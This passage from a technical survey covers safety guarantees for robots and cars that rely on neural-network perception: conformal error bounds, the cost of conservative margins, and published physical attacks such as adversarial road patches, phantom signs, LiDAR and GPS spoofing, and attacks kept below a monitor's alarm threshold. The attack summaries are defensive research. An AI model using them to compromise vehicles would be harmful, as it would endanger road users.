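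If fog rises from 8 to 12 per cent, ρ is 0.04. A target of 90 per cent then requires the 94 per cent quantile, which is 1.5 m. If fog rises to 50 per cent, ρ is 0.42, the required level is above 100 per cent and the radius is infinite. The method gives a finite radius only when ρ is smaller than the failure level. At a failure level of 0.1 per cent, a rise in fog from 8 to 8.2 per cent makes the radius infinite.

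The paper applies the rule separately in each region of the state space to cover shifts caused by the controller. The limit ρ is still an assumption about operation, and calibration data collected before the shift cannot determine it. But for any shift within that limit, the guarantee holds from the start of operation, which matters when an early mistake could destroy the machine.

### Adjusting the radius during operation

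Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, needs no limit on the shift. It changes the working failure level δ_t after each step:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + η(δ − m_t).

Here δ is the target, η is a step size, and m_t is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the working level and widens the next set, and a hit narrows it slightly. Once δ_t falls below zero, the set contains everything and can't miss. Once it exceeds 1, the set is empty and always misses. The working level therefore never strays far outside the range from 0 to 1, and so the misses can't drift far from their target rate. After T steps, the average miss rate differs from δ by at most

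(max{δ₁, 1 − δ₁} + η) / (ηT),

whatever happens in the world. With a target of 5 per cent, a starting level of 5 per cent and η = 0.01, this is 96/T. At ten estimates a second, a ten-second run has T = 100, and the bound says almost nothing. After about 17 minutes it guarantees a miss rate of at most 6 per cent.

That rate still allows more than 30 misses a minute, and the guarantee doesn't restrict when they occur. The misses could happen on every approach to the wall and nowhere else. Prinster and colleagues accordingly describe such guarantees as most meaningful in the long run, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that adaptive methods generally don't give a probability that the controlled system stays safe. Newer variants also guarantee a long-run average, including one described in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that adjusts the score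 as well as the threshold.

The method also requires feedback after each step on whether the set missed. Forecasting provides this, because a pedestrian's position a second from now can be observed a second later. A robot that estimates its distance to a wall doesn't later observe the true distance. If the wall robot has a laser that measures it, six misses in a row push the working level below zero, and the robot stops within a second of entering the fog. But a robot with such a laser could steer by it and leave the camera out of the safety argument. Without the laser, m_t is unknown and the radius can't adapt.

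## What wide bounds cost

A large enough assumed error bound protects the wall robot against any perception error, but the larger the bound, the earlier the robot stops. Conservatism is the performance or feasibility that a controller loses by guarding against errors that mostly do not occur. Some of this loss comes from the width of the error bound, and some from how the proof uses the bound.

### Sources of conservatism

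With an error bound of ε = 1 m everywhere, the measurement-robust rule stops the wall robot at a reading of 3 m, so its true distance from the wall is between 2 and 4 m. Even if the network is exactly right, the robot takes 3.9 seconds instead of 2.8 to get from 10 m to 4 m, and it never comes closer than 3 m.

If engineers can show that the error is at most 10 per cent of the estimate, the nearest possible distance is 0.9d̂. The robot can then keep moving until the estimate is 2.22 m, where it is between 2 and 2.44 m from the wall. At a reading of 10 m, both bounds equal 1 m and permit the same speed, so the robot benefits from the 10 per cent bound only at shorter readings.

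Even a correct bound reduces performance if the controller always assumes the most harmful error within it. Suppose the error stays constant during each approach and is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 m across approaches. With the 1 m bound, the robot ends up within 10 cm of its limit in only 5 per cent of approaches, but it drives cautiously in all of them.

Loose Lipschitz constants have a similar effect. They made the filter for the robot near the pillar subtract five times the necessary margin at a distance of 5 m.

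Using a union bound over time widens the radius. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a 95 per cent guarantee against overestimates needs a radius of 0.33 m for one step and 0.66 m for 100 steps. The wider radius is necessary if the errors at each step are independent, but 0.33 m is enough if the same error persists through the whole run.

Wide bounds also make offline proofs harder to compute. Geng and colleagues point out that loose bounds make the computed set of reachable states grow over time, until it may include states on both sides of a switch, such as the one between cruising and avoiding an obstacle. The verifier then has to follow each branch separately, which can take prohibitively long. Their tool merges branches whose reachable sets overlap, which shortens the computation but adds some conservatism.

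### The doorway

In a narrow space, a wide bound can rule out a task. A robot 0.6 m wide has 0.3 m of clearance in a doorway 0.9 m wide, so its centre must stay within 0.15 m of the middle. If the estimate of its lateral position can be wrong by up to ε in either direction, the estimate must stay at least ε inside each limit. This is possible only if the clearance is at least 2ε, so ε can be at most 0.15 m.

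With ε = 0.2 m, the robot could hit the frame even when its estimate puts it exactly in the middle of the doorway. If all errors up to 0.2 m are equally likely, it would hit the frame in one attempt out of four. The proof treats this doorway the same as one the robot would almost always hit.

The same calculation applies to gaps between obstacles. Dixit and colleagues' walking robot enlarged its boxes around chairs by 0.73 m. When it sees two chairs from a single viewpoint, it can therefore pass between them only if the gap is at least 1.46 m wider than the robot.

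### When no action is safe for every possible state

The mildest effect of a wide bound is slower operation. *Toward Crowd-Sensitive Path Planning* (2017) notes that a large minimum distance from people may reduce the risk of collision but makes the robot wait longer, move more slowly or take longer paths.

A wide bound can also leave a controller with no permitted action. Suppose the wall robot is in a corridor between two walls 5 m apart and must stay at least 2 m from both. If ε = 1 m and the estimated distance to each wall is 2.5 m, the tightened conditions are v ≤ −0.25 m/s for the front wall and v ≥ 0.25 m/s for the rear wall. No speed satisfies both, so the filter's optimisation program is infeasible.

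Standing still would be safe, however. The contradiction arises because the bound allows positions as close as 1.5 m to a wall, and from there the condition requires the robot to back away. The induction in the safety proof shows that the robot is never that close, so the filter may discard those positions. The remaining positions lie between 2 and 3 m from the front wall. The program now has a solution, but the robot must not advance at 2 m and must not reverse at 3 m, so the only permitted speed is zero.

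An aircraft can't stand still, and neither can a Segway, whose motors must keep correcting its balance. Infeasibility is a safety problem for these machines because their motors need a command even when the program has no solution. Adding the slack variable that Cosner and colleagues suggest ensures that the program always has a solution, but the strict guarantee is lost. *Chance Constraint Robust Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2020) simulates sensor noise of constant size, for which no command can meet all the constraints strictly. The controller with slack variables still behaved well in those simulations, but its commands did not meet the strict constraints that the guarantee requires.

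The alternative is a fallback, such as emergency braking. A fallback is safe only if engineers have shown that it works from every state in which it might take over. It also acts on the same uncertain estimate. Hard braking in dense traffic can cause a rear-end collision.

When the set of possible states for a reading is too large for any command to be safe, the algorithm in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* samples the perception system again around that reading, which shrinks the set. Far from the edge of the safe set, a rough estimate is enough, so the algorithm collects few extra samples there.

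The algorithm's developers tested it on a simulated vehicle, a pole balanced on a cart, and a car keeping its lane. They started ten-second runs in states from which the machine would leave the safe set within a second if its command were zero. When the controller used the raw estimates directly, 58, 85 and 61 per cent of runs became unsafe. The new method reduced the share of unsafe runs, and did so faster than spreading the same number of samples evenly over the state space. If perception returns nearly the same reading for very different states, more data can't help, and the algorithm lists those readings. Its sets are valid with 95 per cent confidence for single states, not for whole runs.

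### The freezing robot

A robot freezes when its planner rejects every way forward, although a safe path usually exists. Trautman and Krause explained this problem for robots in crowds in 2010. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, traces one cause to the usual method of predicting people's paths, a Kalman filter that assumes each person keeps a constant velocity. The filter's uncertainty grows with every predicted step, and soon the regions where people might be cover all the space ahead. The robot then stops or makes a large evasive manoeuvre, which can itself be dangerous. In one of Trautman's runs, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

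That uncertainty is about where people will go, not the robot's own state, but a wide perception bound can have the same effect. Suppose the robot near the pillar is at its 1 m limit and could be 0.5 m to the left or right of the line through the pillar's centre. A step to the left is safe from the left-hand position but brings the robot too close from the right-hand one, and the reverse is true of a step to the right. A filter that requires safety at both positions therefore only lets the robot stand still or back away.

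*Frozone* (2020) describes freezing as what happens when the collision-avoidance program computes that every possible velocity may lead to a collision, so the robot halts or oscillates. Its method predicts which pedestrians could cause this and sends the robot on a detour around the area in advance. The method is meant only to make freezing rarer in moderately dense crowds.

Narrower bounds don't prevent all freezing. Trautman shows that a robot can freeze even if its planner is given every person's exact path. When people walk shoulder to shoulder there is no gap between them, although they would make room if the robot approached. He tested planners in 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours. A planner that modelled this mutual avoidance performed about as well as human operators at close to one person per square metre, and one that didn't behaved unsafely more than three times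 as often. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), an ordinary barrier filter given the exact state also stopped for good at the first obstacle, because its condition involved the robot's forward speed but not its turning.

### Bounds that adapt to the task

A radius that varies with the state, like the one Geng and colleagues calibrated for each region, lets the controller be less cautious where perception is accurate. Engineers can also vary the failure level according to how much harm an error would do.

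*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) simulates a robot that uses a camera to follow another. The follower must keep the leader between 0.3 and 3 m away and within about 44 degrees of the centre of its view. A neural network estimates the leader's direction, and its errors are largest near the edge of the image, where they are also most likely to make the follower lose sight of the leader.

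Suganda and Hu divided the states into three regions according to how close the estimate is to any of these limits. From 450 calibration runs, they took each run's largest error in each region and computed a separate radius. The failure level was 1 per cent near the limits, 10 per cent in the middle region and 45 per cent in the interior. The margin changes gradually between regions, because a sudden change could make the command jump. They then compared four controllers over 100 runs each:

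| Margin for perception error | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| One small radius, from errors in the interior | 23% |
| One large radius, from errors near the limits | 73% |
| A separate radius for each region | 95% |

The small radius was too small near the limits. Suganda and Hu report that the large one was so large that it often left the filter with no feasible command, even when the leader was well within view. As a result, the most cautious controller still failed in 27 of 100 runs.

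The adaptive method gives up most of the formal guarantee. By the union bound, a run that visits all three regions is safe with probability at least 1 − (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.45), or 44 per cent. Suganda and Hu attribute part of the gap between this bound and the observed 95 per cent to the theorem counting every error beyond the radius as a failure, although such errors rarely matter in the interior. This is plausible, but it means that the higher figure is supported by simulation and not by the theorem.

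The proof also has a gap. It relies on the filter to keep the estimate within the tightened limits, and the filter's condition assumes that the estimate follows the robots' equations of motion. But the network chooses one of 21 angles, so its estimate jumps by about 4 degrees at a time.

The method still wastes some margin because its score combines the errors in distance and in both angles into one number, so a large error in the leader's direction also tightens the limits on distance.

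### Probability distributions in place of bounds

Walia and colleagues replace the radius with a margin proportional to the standard deviation of the state estimate. For a limit on one variable and a risk level of 0.1 per cent, their formula sets the margin at 3.37 standard deviations. If the wall robot's distance estimate had a standard deviation of 10 cm, the robot would keep its estimate 34 cm inside the limit. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, the margin would be 3.4 cm. The margin shrinks when good measurements arrive and grows while there are none.

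In their one-dimensional simulation, the typical tracking error fell from 0.248 with an ordinary Kalman filter to 0.013 with one that models how noise grows with the state. On a winding path in two dimensions, it fell from 3.573 to 0.341. The size of these gains depends on how often the simulated sensor delivered a measurement, which the researchers set to once every ten seconds to make the differences more visible.

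Walia and colleagues did not test a fixed worst-case bound, but their one-dimensional simulation allows a rough estimate of how far it would keep the system from the limit. The limit is 5.0, and measurements are on average 10 per cent too high plus 0.01, so the error at the limit is about 0.51. A filter that allows for an error of 0.51 in either direction would keep the reading at or below 4.49, which corresponds to a true position of at most about 4.07. With the new filter, the system reached 4.96. Much of the difference arises because the symmetric bound treats a known, harmless bias as an error that could go either way.

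The method depends on a correct noise model and also gives up the worst-case guarantee. Each measurement shifts the estimate suddenly, which can move it outside the filter's safe set. The theory bounds the probability of this for normally distributed noise but doesn't rule it out.

### Adjustable margins

Engineers can also keep one error bound and vary the margin that the filter derives from it. With ε = 1 m, the wall robot's standard margin takes 0.5 m/s off its speed at every distance. To stay safe, though, the robot only has to stand still by the time the estimate reads 3 m. The rule

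v = 0.5(d̂ − 2) − 0.5e^(−(d̂ − 3)/2)

achieves this and takes off only about 0.015 m/s at 10 m. It is safe if the robot can change speed immediately. With weaker brakes the margin must begin to grow further from the wall, and engineers have to work out how far.

*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* compares three versions of this idea for a filter whose margin depends on two parameters. With fixed parameters, the robot slowed down earlier and strayed further from its path than with parameters that depend on the distance to the edge of the safe set. The third version adapts the parameters during operation and raises the margin only near the edge. In simulation, all three kept the robot safe under bounded errors, and the second and third performed similarly.

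The tunable version still violated the safety constraint in a test where the uncertainty changed over time. With no margin, the robot fell off a platform and tipped over after 24 seconds.

Raising the parameters everywhere doesn't solve the problem either. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that very large values make the command so sensitive to the state that a small estimation error changes it drastically. The filter can then tolerate less error than it could with a smaller margin.

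### Moving to see better

A robot can also act to reduce its current uncertainty, which all the remedies so far take as given. Suppose the wall robot has stopped at a reading of 3 m because glare makes errors of 1 m possible. If it can move sideways to a spot where the error is at most 0.2 m, it can then advance to a reading of 2.2 m.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) applies this idea to robots that lose track of their own position. People standing around a robot can hide the landmarks it uses to locate itself, so waiting may not help, and the robot has to choose where to move and where to point its camera. The method steers the robot to positions with many recognisable features. *Curiosity-based Robot Navigation under Uncertainty in Crowded Environments* (2021) instead estimates the uncertainty in real time and plans paths that keep it low.

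These detours take time, and the robot must make them while its uncertainty is still large. In the doorway, a robot with an error of 0.2 m has open space behind it, so it can back off and look for a better view. In the 5 m corridor with ε = 1 m, the robot isn't allowed to move, so it can't reach a better viewpoint. A guarantee would also need a valid error bound for each viewpoint, including those the robot hasn't visited yet.

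### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Miao and colleagues leave the controller unchanged and use the preimage of a perception contract to correct the estimate it receives. At each step, the program:

1. finds the preimage of the current estimate (the true states compatible with it);
2. discards states outside the invariant set R;
3. picks the remaining state with the highest risk score;
4. passes this state to the controller as if it were the true one.

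The safety proof requires a risk score such that any action that keeps a state in R also keeps every less risky state in R. If the network conforms to the contract, the true state is in the preimage, and by induction it is also in R, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. The controller's action keeps the chosen state in R, so it keeps the true state there too.

For the wall robot, the nearest distance is the riskiest, because any speed that is safe at 3 m is also safe at 5 m. Following another car works similarly. Steering is harder to treat this way, because an action that brings a car back from the left edge of its lane pushes a car at the right edge out of it. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk score by trial and error to make the property hold.

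They computed the preimage with a Bayesian neural network rather than from a verified contract. They trained the network, whose weights are random variables, on about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states from three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. Running it repeatedly on one estimate gives different answers, which together make up the set of possible states.

They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA on a car that keeps its lane and follows a vehicle ahead. The networks YOLO and LaneNet, with a depth camera, estimated the distance to the vehicle and the car's position and angle in the lane. They ran 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With the true values in place of the estimates, the car was safe in all 54. With the estimates, it was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios but crashed or left its lane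 in the other 45, all in fog and rain of varying severity. With the correction, it was safe in the same nine and in 33 of the other 45.

Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining scenarios and found that the true state was sometimes outside the learned set, so the theorem did not apply. On test data, the set contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of cases.

The results also differ by controller, which the averages don't show. The correction recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with the simple kinematic steering rule, 12 of 15 with the Stanley controller and 6 of 15 with Pure Pursuit. Perception, roads and weather were the same for all three. Either some controllers took the car to states that the learned set covered badly, or they performed worse when the set was wrong.

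The 33 recovered scenarios took only 2.8 per cent longer on average than with perfect perception, and no scenario took more than 5.2 per cent longer. In clear weather, where the car was already safe without any correction, the average increase was 2.6 per cent. These figures exclude the 12 scenarios the car did not finish. A larger set would probably have contained the true state in more of those, but it would also have slowed the car in the scenarios that were already safe.

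## Attacks that push the error past the bound

The error bounds in the previous sections are for errors caused by weather, distance and imperfect training. An attacker can search for the input that causes the largest error and then present it to the machine.

Suppose engineers have calibrated the wall robot's error radius at 0.4 m, so that the error stays within it with 99 per cent probability, and the robot's rule is v = 0.5(d̂ − 2.4). At 5 m from the wall it drives at 1.3 m/s. An attacker then alters what the camera sees, and the network returns 30 m, an error of 25 m, which is more than 60 times the radius. The rule now gives a speed of 13.8 m/s. Even if the robot's top speed is 4 m/s, it crosses the 2 m limit after 0.75 seconds and hits the wall half a second later.

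The 99 per cent figure can still be correct, because it covers only images that arise in the same way as the calibration images. An attacker picks the conditions w that make the error e(s, w) largest, and a limit on how often large errors occur does not limit their size. An error that occurs naturally in one image in a million will occur whenever an attacker reproduces its cause. Natural shift also makes images in operation differ from the calibration images, but nobody steers it towards the worst case ("When calibration data do not match operation").

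The control claim still holds under attack, so an attacker who only corrupts perception must push the error past the bound to make the robot unsafe. Widening the bound to cover a 25 m error would not work, because the robot would then stand still at every reading below 27 m. Engineers instead need a threat model that states what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows.

### Road patches, phantom objects and altered signs

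*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car centred in its lane. It found that a patch on the road, patterned to look like dirt, can bend the lane lines that OpenPilot's neural network detects. OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn, so at 45 mph a single bad image moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm before the next image arrives. The patch therefore has to mislead the network in a long series of images, each of which depends on how far the car has already swerved.

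In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the road patch pushed the computed path out of the lane in at least 97.5 per cent of cases. This took 0.9 seconds on average, less than the 2.5 seconds an average driver needs to react. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. On a printed road at one-twelfth scale, OpenPilot's real camera and software output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left with the patch and 0.9 degrees to the right without it. The researchers also tested a Toyota Camry travelling at 28 mph, but fed a simulated attack into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs, and its automatic emergency braking never triggered. Nobody drove a full-size car over a full-size patch, and the results cover only one product.

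Commercial cars have reacted to objects that do not exist. *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, reports that a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard made Tesla's Autopilot stop in the middle of the road. It also describes tests of a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance device, in which projected images caused braking, false sign notices and steering into the oncoming lane. A bound in metres fits such errors badly because, if the estimate is the distance to the nearest obstacle, the error is the whole gap between the phantom and whatever is really ahead.

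Altered traffic signs cause a perception system to misclassify a sign rather than misjudge a distance. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, using printed signs that consistently fooled a car's sign reader in real driving conditions. Later tests on more cars, described below, had much weaker results.

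### False laser and satellite signals

LiDAR measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so false pulses can create or hide objects. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an attack that created a false obstacle 2 to 8 m in front of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system. In another, an object on a vehicle's roof hid the whole vehicle from LiDAR detection in 80 per cent of cases.

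Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, attacked an experimental vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware on a private road. They ran the test that removes an obstacle from the scan at 5 km/h to avoid damage, so it is weak evidence about stopping distances at road speed. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, targeted vehicles that locate themselves by matching laser scans. Their false points made the estimated position drift even in cities and buildings, where detailed surroundings often defeat simpler attacks. Jamming is a cruder attack that replaces nearly all of the scan with noise. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), earlier research showed that existing countermeasures could not prevent a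 car from failing to detect pedestrians.

GPS attacks show most clearly how an attack differs from noise. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studied Baidu Apollo's localisation software, which combines GPS, LiDAR and motion sensors in a Kalman filter and is normally accurate to about 5 cm. The paper computed how far the most effective false GPS signal could move the position estimate at different moments of a recorded drive. In 71 per cent of cases the error stayed below 50 cm, too little to push the car off the road, which takes more than 90 cm. But at a few moments, when its own estimate was uncertain, the filter gave the false signal so much weight that it began to reject correct readings from its other sensors, and the error grew exponentially to more than 2 m.

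Random GPS faults would rarely coincide with such moments, but an attacker can wait for them. On each of six recorded sensor traces, an attack with well-chosen settings pushed the estimate far enough to take a car off the road within two minutes in at least 97 per cent of attempts. It took less than 35 seconds on average. These results come from recorded data, so no car actually left the road.

### Fooled detectors that do not cause a violation

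Many attack studies count the images in which a detector fails. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether these failures make a car break a traffic rule. They printed stop signs from earlier attacks, filmed them from 4 to 45 m away and measured how often four detectors missed them. The best attack hid the sign in 71 per cent of cases. They then simulated a car with the same miss rates and a tracker, planner and controller. None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

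A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 m to brake. With one of the attacked signs, the detector still found the sign in 90 per cent of images taken between 15 and 20 m away, and the tracker retained it from then on. Most of the misses did no harm because they happened further away.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances at which the car has to decide, and the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average. For one attack at 35 mph it rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The original finding also depends on components of the car other than the detector. In a separate test with three tracker settings and two braking strengths, the same unmodified attack caused violations in 18 per cent of runs on average, all of them with the weaker brakes. An earlier attack that hides pedestrians caused collisions in 47 per cent of runs even before the redesign. The simulation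 also dropped detections independently in each image. Suppose a tracker deletes an object after six consecutive misses. At a miss rate of 60 per cent, the probability that any given six images in a row are all misses is only about 5 per cent. A real patch may make the detector miss the object in many consecutive images, so the simulation may understate the danger.

Attacks also rarely succeeded in tests on commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, drove four car models from major brands towards altered stop and speed-limit signs. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times each. The car displayed the sign correctly every time in 28 combinations. The attack worked every time in the other two, both on the same model's stop-sign function. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared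 with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original studies when they transferred their attacks to unfamiliar networks.

Three of the four models remembered a sign's type and place until the car had passed it, even when the researchers hid the sign for 60 seconds. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of working at each, it succeeds overall only 35 per cent of the time. The same memory makes false signs more effective, because the attack needs to work only once. An attack with a 10 per cent chance of creating a sign at each of the ten moments succeeds 65 per cent of the time.

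The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so it has more time to detect the sign. The attackers also had no access to the cars' networks. The low success rate may therefore not hold at road speed or against someone who has reverse-engineered the system.

These results don't show that an error bound held. The stop-sign detector's error exceeded any reasonable bound in most images, but the car still stopped because its tracker had remembered earlier detections. A proof that requires every estimate to stay within the bound gives no guarantee for that run, although the run was safe. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from simulation or slow driving, so *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware. *RACF*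 (2026), a framework that corrects the estimated distance to objects, counts late braking as a failure in its physical patch trials and compares the attack's duration with the car's reaction time.

### Guarantees for small pixel changes

One defence is to make the bound hold for every image close to the one the camera would have taken without the attack. Closeness usually means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's numbers. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that ordinary conformal sets need this protection because changes too small for people to notice can sharply reduce how often the sets contain the truth.

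Suppose changing an image by a distance r changes the wall robot's estimate by at most Lr. If the overestimate on the unaltered image is at most q, it is at most q + Lr on the altered image. A radius of q + Lr therefore keeps the original coverage probability for every change of up to r. With q = 0.4 m, L = 0.1 m and r = 3, the radius is 0.7 m. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks with a bounded L for this purpose. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and Kuipers, 2024) instead uses neural network verifiers, and its method also works for numerical estimates such as distances. Both approaches still require the unaltered images to be exchangeable with the calibration images.

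A limit on pixel changes covers very few physical changes. In a 512 by 256 image with three colours and values from 0 to 1, a sticker that covers 1 per cent of the image and changes each value by 0.3 produces a pixel distance of about 19, far above the limit of 3. Brightening the whole image by 0.01 produces a pixel distance of 6.3, so a thin cloud could also exceed the limit. Raising the limit to 19 would add 1.9 m to the radius and cover the sticker at only one distance from the wall. When the robot halves its distance to the wall, the sticker fills four times the area and the pixel distance doubles.

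Some certificates limit the altered area instead of the amount of change. They have the same difficulty, since a sticker that fills 1 per cent of the image at 10 m fills 25 per cent at 2 m. Attacks on other sensors don't involve pixels. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to add objects to LiDAR scans and remove real ones. The laser pulses were genuine and the sensor worked correctly, but the false scans led Autoware to drive hazardously.

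Filtering the image before it reaches the network doesn't solve the problem either. Sato and colleagues tried five such filters against their road patch, and the attack succeeded in at least 99 per cent of cases at settings that didn't harm normal driving. They suggest that the filters failed because they were designed for changes people can't see, and the patch is visible.

### Limiting the number of compromised sensors

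Another approach allows false readings of any size but limits how many sensors the attacker controls. Suppose the wall robot has three distance sensors, each accurate to 0.4 m, and uses the middle reading. If an attacker makes one sensor report 30 m, the middle reading still falls within the range of the other two sensors' readings, so its error is at most 0.4 m. If the attacker controls two sensors, both can report 30 m, which makes the middle reading 30 m and removes the protection.

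Secure state estimation extends this idea to sensors that each measure only part of the state. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) calls a linear system k-sparse observable if any k sensors can be removed and the rest still determine its state. Without noise, exact recovery is possible against k compromised sensors if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable. The factor of 2 arises because two candidate states can each disagree with a different set of k sensors. With p sensors, both candidates must therefore agree with at least p − 2k of the same sensors. If any p − 2k sensors determine the state, the candidates must be the same. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) concludes that no method can reliably recover the state once half or more of the sensors are compromised.

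In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) handle cases where several states remain possible by computing all of them and choosing a command that meets the control barrier condition for each. If the wall robot has only a camera reading of 30 m and a laser reading of 5 m, it can act on the 5 m reading and drive at 1.5 m/s. This is safe whichever sensor is compromised, but an attacker can stop the robot anywhere by making one sensor report 2 m. The method also assumes linear motion, noise-free readings from uncompromised sensors, and an attacker who doesn't switch sensors during the run.

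Ordinary fusion doesn't provide this protection. The GPS attack falsified only one of Apollo's sources, but the Kalman filter has no rule that makes its estimate follow the majority. Counting sensors also assumes that each attack affects only one of them, but a mirror can cause errors in both a camera and a LiDAR. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of how sensor attacks spread through a vehicle's software, finds that hiding an object from LiDAR leads to a collision when LiDAR dominates the fusion and the attack is sustained at close range.

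A car can also check its sensors against those of other vehicles. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, compare a car's scan with those of neighbouring cars to estimate where obstacles are, and their controller is guaranteed to avoid the estimated positions. They assume that an attacker can typically deceive only one vehicle at a time. However, an attacker can also falsify the data that vehicles share. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulates such attacks. Making a car in the next lane appear to be in the victim's path caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads, slowing the victim by 11.7 km/h on average. Making a stopped car appear to be out of the path suppressed braking and led to collisions. A defence called PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 runs.

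### Attacks that stay below the alarm

A jump from 5 to 30 m within a tenth of a second is physically impossible, and a simple consistency monitor would catch it. Suppose the wall robot tracks its distance with an observer that uses its own speed v:

rate of change of d̂ = −v + K(y − d̂).

Here y is the measured distance and K, the correction gain, is 1 per second. An alarm sounds if y and d̂ differ by more than 0.2 m.

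An attacker who controls the measurement can keep y 0.2 m above d̂ without ever setting off the alarm. This raises the estimate at 0.2 m/s, while the robot's motion lowers it. Under the rule v = 0.5(d̂ − 2.4), the two effects balance when the estimate is 2.8 m and the robot is driving at 0.2 m/s. The estimate then stays at 2.8 m while the robot keeps moving toward the wall. A robot that starts 5 m from the wall passes the 2 m limit after about 5 seconds and hits the wall after about 14.

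Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, analyse this attack for linear systems with bounded disturbances. They prove that the error can stay bounded only if errors in the state die out without correction from measurements. An error in the wall robot's position doesn't die out this way, so no alarm threshold above zero gives that error a finite bound.

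Their example is a system in which errors do die out. Its error bound is 1.22 in normal operation and 19.37 under an undetected attack. About 5.0 of the 19.37 remains even if the attacker injects nothing, because the true measurements no longer correct the estimate. The attacker can add the other 14.4 without setting off the alarm. In simulation, the observer-based barrier filter of Agrawal and Panagou kept the system safe under normal disturbances with a margin based on 1.22. Under attack, the system settled in an unsafe state with the same filter and margin. It stayed safe with a margin based on 19.37, but that bound is about 16 times as wide.

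Lowering the threshold reduces only the attacker's share of the error bound, and lowering it too far causes false alarms. In this example, even a threshold of zero would leave an error bound four times the normal one. Stafström and colleagues also propose a gain that gives measurements less weight, which reduces the bound under attack but usually increases it in normal operation.

No monitor protects every machine. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) derives conditions under which an attacker can force a machine into an unsafe region without triggering any detector. Machines whose uncontrolled motion diverges quickly, such as a Segway, are more vulnerable. A monitor can also use a reference that the attacker can't reach. Nagata and colleagues check the laser-based position against dead reckoning from inertial sensors, and report that this detects their own attack and reduces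 the drift. This protection works only if the attacker hasn't compromised the inertial sensors, and their own errors accumulate, which leaves room for a slow attack.

### Stating the threat model

A bound that takes attackers into account must hold for every state in the invariant set and every condition in the operating domain, like the bounds in earlier sections, and also for every alteration in a stated set A. For the robot with three distance sensors, A could be "any false readings from one sensor". If each sensor's error stays within 0.4 m throughout a run with 99 per cent probability, the middle reading's error does too with at least 97 per cent probability. The figure is 97 rather than 98 because an attacker who notices that one sensor is already wrong can compromise another.

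The probability that a run violates the bound is then at most 3 per cent plus the probability of an attack outside A. Engineers cannot estimate that second term from a calibration set, because it depends on who wants to attack the robot and what equipment they have. They can report the 3 per cent as a measured result, but they have to defend the choice of A by argument, and the argument can become outdated. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), earlier LiDAR attacks all assumed an attacker outside the sensor, who has to keep interfering with it physically. The paper's own attack uses malware inside the sensor, which the attacker activates remotely with a modulated signal. Assuming that at most one sensor is compromised may be reasonable if an attacker has to aim a laser at each one, but it is much harder to defend if all three run software from the same supplier.

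## Can the assumed bound be checked?

Suppose the wall robot's engineers claim that its network never overestimates the distance by more than 0.4 m. People could mean four different things when they call this claim verifiable:

- Engineers can prove the bound from a model of the camera, the network or the data.
- Engineers can estimate by testing how often the error exceeds the bound.
- The robot can observe at run time that the error has exceeded the bound.
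- Investigators can detect a violation after an accident, by comparing the logged estimates with a reconstruction of what happened.

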